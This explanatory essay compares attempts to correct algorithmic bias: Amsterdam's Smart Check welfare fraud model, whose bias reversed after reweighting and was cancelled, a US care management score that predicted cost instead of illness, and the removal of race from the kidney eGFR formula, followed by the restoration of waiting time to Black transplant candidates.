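Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. According to figures from a city adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up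 to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 inputs, including earlier welfare applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

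The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively.

Amsterdam used the kinds of remedy that a city can apply by itself. It wrote a *Fairness Handbook* in 2022, according to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), and it tested Smart Check, its welfare fraud model, for bias. It also planned human review of the applications that the model flagged. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, says that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff also received training on automation bias.

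The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, objected. In response, the city dropped some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the committee asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment despite this request.

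### The first test

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then rechecked the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. The city's main measure was the *false positive share*. Unlike the false positive rate, it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number of people in the group. The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

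By this measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to get a wrong flag as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
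| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Only the false discovery rate is worse for Dutch applicants. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate shows that nothing was wrong for 40 per cent of non-Dutch and 53 per cent of Dutch applicants. The measures were bound to conflict because the base rates differed, at about 60 and 47 per cent.

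If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70 per cent, the same as for Dutch applicants, while catching the same faulty applications, the model would have been fair by the city's own measure. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one. The gap in false discovery rates (the share of flags that are wrong) would have grown from 6 to 12 percentage points, because only 28 per cent of flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong.

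### How reweighting works

The city tried to correct the model by *reweighting* its training data. Here is the standard version of the method, applied to 1,000 invented cases:

1. The developer sorts the past cases by nationality and by whether they deserved investigation.
2. For each of the four resulting groups, the developer calculates how many cases there would be if nationality and the need for investigation were unrelated. Half of all the cases deserved investigation, so half of each nationality should have.
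3. Dividing this expected number by the actual number gives the weight of each case.

| Past cases | Actual | Expected | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western, deserved investigation | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, did not | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, did not | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

4. The developer trains the model again. A mistake on a case with a weight of 1.43 now counts 1.43 times as much as an ordinary mistake. In the weighted data, half of each nationality deserved investigation, so an input that only reveals nationality no longer helps the model to predict.
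5. The new model scores applicants as before. It does not need to know their nationality, so the city avoids setting a different threshold for each group.

Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as those in the table. In tests, the new model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western nationalities. It also seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

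The correction had side effects that the city's main measure did not capture. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and this gap grew too. The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained.

### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on real applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Both biases had reversed since the first test.

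The model also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city could have allowed this without risk to applicants by returning to the method of the first test, in which flags had no consequences. But the model offered no clear gain in accuracy to justify its bias, so there was little reason to keep using it on real applicants.

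### Why the bias reversed

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations, because cases that deserved investigation were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applications. If the shares were 50 and 7 per cent and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean a 56 per cent chance that a case deserved investigation in the training data, but only about a 9 per cent chance among ordinary applications. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations.

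But the lower base rate doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. In the first test, relatively few non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications, which limited how many the model could wrongly flag. Most ordinary applicants have nothing wrong with theirs, so this limit almost disappears among them. If nothing else had changed, a model with equal false positive shares in the test should have been worse for non-Dutch applicants in the pilot, but it was worse for Dutch ones.

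The reweighting may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023. The city had reweighted data from past investigations, most of which began because a caseworker was suspicious, whereas the pilot covered every new application. Overcorrection could explain why the bias by nationality reversed. But the bias by gender also reversed, even though the city had not reweighted the data by gender, so a change in the applicants or in how staff judged them probably contributed too.

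Some of the reversal could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A rate 22 per cent higher among women would mean 98 wrong flags. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, also a 22 per cent difference, the probability of a gap at least that large would be only about one in thirty.

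The way wrong flags were recorded is another possible cause, because a flag counted as wrong only if staff decided the application did not deserve investigation. If the staff in the pilot cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily than others, the model would have seemed biased against those two groups even if it was not. The evidence can't rule this out. Several of these causes probably combined, and the city stopped before it could separate them.

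The journalists' data has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. The figures it sent for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not measure how the model treated, for example, women with a migration background.

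### The case for abandoning such systems

Some critics think that cities should not try to repair models like Smart Check at all. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that work on bias distracts people from asking whether a system should exist. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, made a similar case against Smart Check. He and other critics relied on several arguments:

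- It is wrong to treat people as suspects because of what others with similar records did. Equal error rates do not answer this objection.
- A correction for nationality can leave a bias against, say, migrant women in certain postcodes, and there are too many such combinations to test.
- Officials can hide behind a model, which makes its mistakes harder to challenge.
- The money could do more good elsewhere. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it.

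Kersing's (2026) doctoral thesis on Rotterdam, based on interviews and other qualitative research, provides some support for the third argument. She found that data-driven technologies made it harder to see who was accountable and made dealings with the welfare office more impersonal. This is evidence of how such systems affect people, but not of whether they wrongly accuse more people than caseworkers do.

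The pilot's results fit the second argument, since correcting one bias left others in place or made them worse. The Participation Council's figure of 3 per cent is less persuasive, because Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud. The first argument is the hardest to settle with evidence, but it also applies to caseworkers, who judge applicants partly by their experience with other people.

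Withdrawing the model also did not end discrimination in Amsterdam. The city went back to caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the corrected model treated worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center that cancelling it was "a bit like no decision", because the old process has biases of its own.

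Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. The case for abandoning the model is therefore strongest if it also covers the investigations. The city could investigate fewer people or make the investigations less intrusive, whether a model or caseworkers select the cases. It could also check some applications at random, which would show how many errors caseworkers miss in each group. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

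## Medical algorithms corrected after use

Amsterdam never established why its model's bias had reversed, but in two American medical cases researchers traced the disparity to a single cause. In a score that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, the cause was the target variable. In a formula for kidney function, it was an adjustment for race. Correcting the score reduced a measured disparity, and correcting the formula also led to more transplants for Black patients.

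### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run *care management* programmes, which give patients with complex health problems extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scores to decide who needs them most. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for its programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored in roughly the top half.

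The score did not use race, but at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient would be. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor, and that mistrust and doctors' own biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. The score predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white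 patients. An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the hospital was overlooking. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

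The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three models of their own, identical except for the target variable. These are the results for the top 3 per cent of patients:

| Target variable | Black share of selected patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
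| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients loses nothing by predicting illness, but one that mainly wants to save money might prefer to predict avoidable cost.

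Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

### Whether the corrected score reached patients

The researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of illness and cost,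 and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the target variable caused most of the disparity, but weaker evidence that changing the target corrected it. The new target included a prediction of health, so we would expect it to improve results on a measure of health. That measure also counts only diagnosed conditions, so patients who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. The test also only rescored past patients and didn't change anyone's care.

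In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the product. That October, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune. That was true, but the complaint was that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

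In *AI Will Transform Medicine and the Health Care System*, Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". No published study seems to compare patients' care before and after a hospital adopted the corrected score. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, again reports that predicting illness raised the Black share from 14 to 27 per cent, but describes the retrained model as a "candidate".

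Such gaps are common in medicine. *The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2024) reviewed 63 studies of algorithms and of attempts to make them fairer. Fifty-one were modelling studies, five compared outcomes before and after a change, and only one was a randomised trial.

### The race adjustment in the kidney formula

Researchers fitted the kidney formula to data much as a developer fits a machine learning model, and it raises the same questions about correction. The formula is simple enough to work out on a calculator, and few people would call it machine learning.

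Doctors judge kidney function partly from *creatinine*, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A formula turns the creatinine level into an *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR), which falls as the kidneys fail. From 1999, a standard formula gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same creatinine level. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Effort to Remedy Harm from a Race-Based Kidney Test* (2026), this adjustment relied on studies with few Black participants and on a false theory about differences in creatinine.

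Researchers published a revised formula with a race adjustment in 2009 and one without it in 2021. For men with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, they are:

- **2009:** eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if the patient is Black
- **2021:** eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7:

| Formula | If he is Black | If he is not Black |
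| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney, which counts towards their priority, when they begin dialysis or when their eGFR falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. Under the 2009 formula, this man could start building up time if he was white but not if he was Black.

If he is Black, he can start at a creatinine of about 3.6 under the new formula, but under the old one he would have had to wait until it reached about 3.8. By then, his eGFR by the new formula would have fallen from 20 to 18.3. That delay would be about ten months if his eGFR fell by two points a year, and longer if his kidneys failed more slowly.

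### Returning the lost time

In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force on the use of race in formulas that estimate kidney function, and in 2021 it recommended a formula without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for all American transplant programmes, barred race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. This helped new candidates, but people already on the waiting list kept the late start dates that the old formulas had given them.

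OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* records that the network's board unanimously approved a remedy that December. It took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave programmes a year to carry it out:

1. The transplant programme identifies the Black candidates on its list.
2. Its staff search old medical records for kidney tests from before each candidate's waiting time began.
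3. They recalculate the results without race and look for the earliest date on which the candidate would have qualified.
4. They send the evidence to OPTN, which moves the candidate's start date back.

One patient, whose story Good Morning America told, saw her start date move from April 2019 to 2015.

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026), which summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. The median credit was 1.7 years and the total was 51,061 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which also reports that 7,484 of the credited candidates had received a transplant by the end of the study. Many of them would eventually have received one without the credit, so this number does not measure the credit's effect.

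Khazanchi and colleagues estimated that effect by looking for a sudden change in transplant rates when the policy began. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Anything else that increased transplants in early 2023 would probably have helped both groups, so the credit is the most likely explanation. Both rates then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, so the decline does not indicate that Black candidates in particular were losing their gains.

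The gain did not remove the racial gap, since white patients still had the highest transplant rate. The study counted transplants but did not measure how long patients lived or how healthy they were afterwards.

### Who missed out

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some had no claim to it, because their kidney disease went undiagnosed until they needed dialysis and the formula had not delayed them. Others may have had a claim they could not prove. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one hospital considered eligible:

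| Outcome | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Received credit | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 104 patients without records are the most troubling case, because the remedy works best for people who had regular blood tests and whose hospitals kept the results. Patients with less access to care are less likely to have such records, and the same lack of access led the care management score to underestimate how sick Black patients were. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some transplant centres may also have had more staff than others to search for old tests, which could be held by a different health system in another part of the country.

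The credit also did not help people who never got onto the waitlist. A physician quoted in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* considers getting onto the list the main remaining obstacle for Black patients and others.

### Objections to the credit

Kidneys are scarce, so moving one candidate up the list moves others down. About 31 per cent of the candidates in Khazanchi and colleagues' study were Black. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for them would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for the others. The study instead estimated a gain of 0.6 for the others, too small to distinguish from no change. The number of transplants was growing, which probably offset much of the loss. Other candidates may still have received fewer of the additional kidneys than they would have without the credit,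 but there is no sign of levelling down, which would have left them worse off than before.

Only Black candidates can receive the credit, because the old formula raised only Black patients' results and so only they could have lost time because of it. The rule can also look like disparate treatment, but a rule that offered credit to "anyone whose result a race adjustment had raised" would cover the same people without mentioning Black patients. This makes the credit easier to defend than a separate threshold for each race, which can favour people whom the system never harmed.

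The new formula also disadvantages some other patients. A white man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.5 has an eGFR of 19.2 under the 2009 formula but 20.4 under the 2021 formula, so he now has to wait a little longer to qualify. Doctors can tell whether this is an error only by measuring his kidney function directly. If the older studies were right that Black and white patients with equal kidney function differ in average creatinine, any single formula will tend to give results that are too low for one group and too high for the other. Doctors also use eGFR to set doses of some medicines, so an estimate that is too high can lead to an excessive dose.

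### Why the kidney correction went further

Both medical disparities had a known cause, but only the kidney formula let hospitals calculate what each patient had lost. They could redo the calculation from an old blood test without the multiplier to find when the patient should have qualified. An employer that discovers bias in its hiring software usually cannot tell which rejected applicants would have got the job.

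The outcome was also easy to measure because researchers could use a national transplant database to compare rates before and after the policy. Patients who gain or lose places in care management are spread across hospitals that run different programmes, and the benefit of a place is harder to measure than the number of transplants.

The authority to require a change probably mattered most. OPTN could require every kidney programme in the country to change its formula and review its waiting list. Of the 232 programmes active in July 2023, only 12 had confirmed by then that their review was complete, so a firm deadline was probably also necessary. No single body could order every hospital and insurer to stop using predicted cost as a measure of need. New York's regulators could put pressure on one company, but other companies and non-profit organisations used the same approach.

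OPTN could also restore the time on the list that candidates had lost because of the formula, whereas the Dutch government could only pay money to parents who had lost their homes or custody of their children. Removing race from the formula without crediting candidates for the lost time would have left thousands of them behind people who had become ill later.

These explanations are plausible but unproven, because they come from comparing a few cases. The kidney correction was also slow, since the adjustment had been in use for more than 20 years when the task force recommended removing it.

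### When removing race makes a formula worse

Unlike in the kidney case, including race in a medical formula can help Black patients. *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality* reports that a model predicting the risk of colorectal cancer underestimated Black participants' risk when race was left out. Black people made up 74.4 per cent of the higher-risk half when the model included race, but only 66.1 per cent when it did not. A clinic that used the model without race to choose people for screening would therefore have overlooked more Black people.

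Incomplete family histories are one likely reason. Suppose the risk of cancer is 4 per cent for people with a family history of it and 2 per cent for everyone else. Of 1,000 Black patients, 200 have such a history, but only 100 have it on record. The other 900 appear to have no family history, yet their average risk is 2.2 per cent because 100 of them do have one. If white patients' records are complete, those with no recorded history have a risk of 2 per cent. A model that cannot use race has to give both groups the same estimate, which will be too low for the Black patients. Better records would solve the problem without using race, but they take time to collect.

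Changes to lung function formulas have had more mixed effects. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that European and American medical societies endorsed a version that does not use race in 2023. This version probably helps doctors to recognise lung disease earlier in Black patients, and it may improve their access to lung transplants. But the lower readings it gives these patients can also count against them, for instance when a surgeon decides whether they are fit enough for an operation.

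Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues advise organisations to check a model's target variable before its inputs. If a model predicts the right target, including race may make its predictions more accurate for everyone. The care management score never used race, and removing inputs would not have corrected its target.
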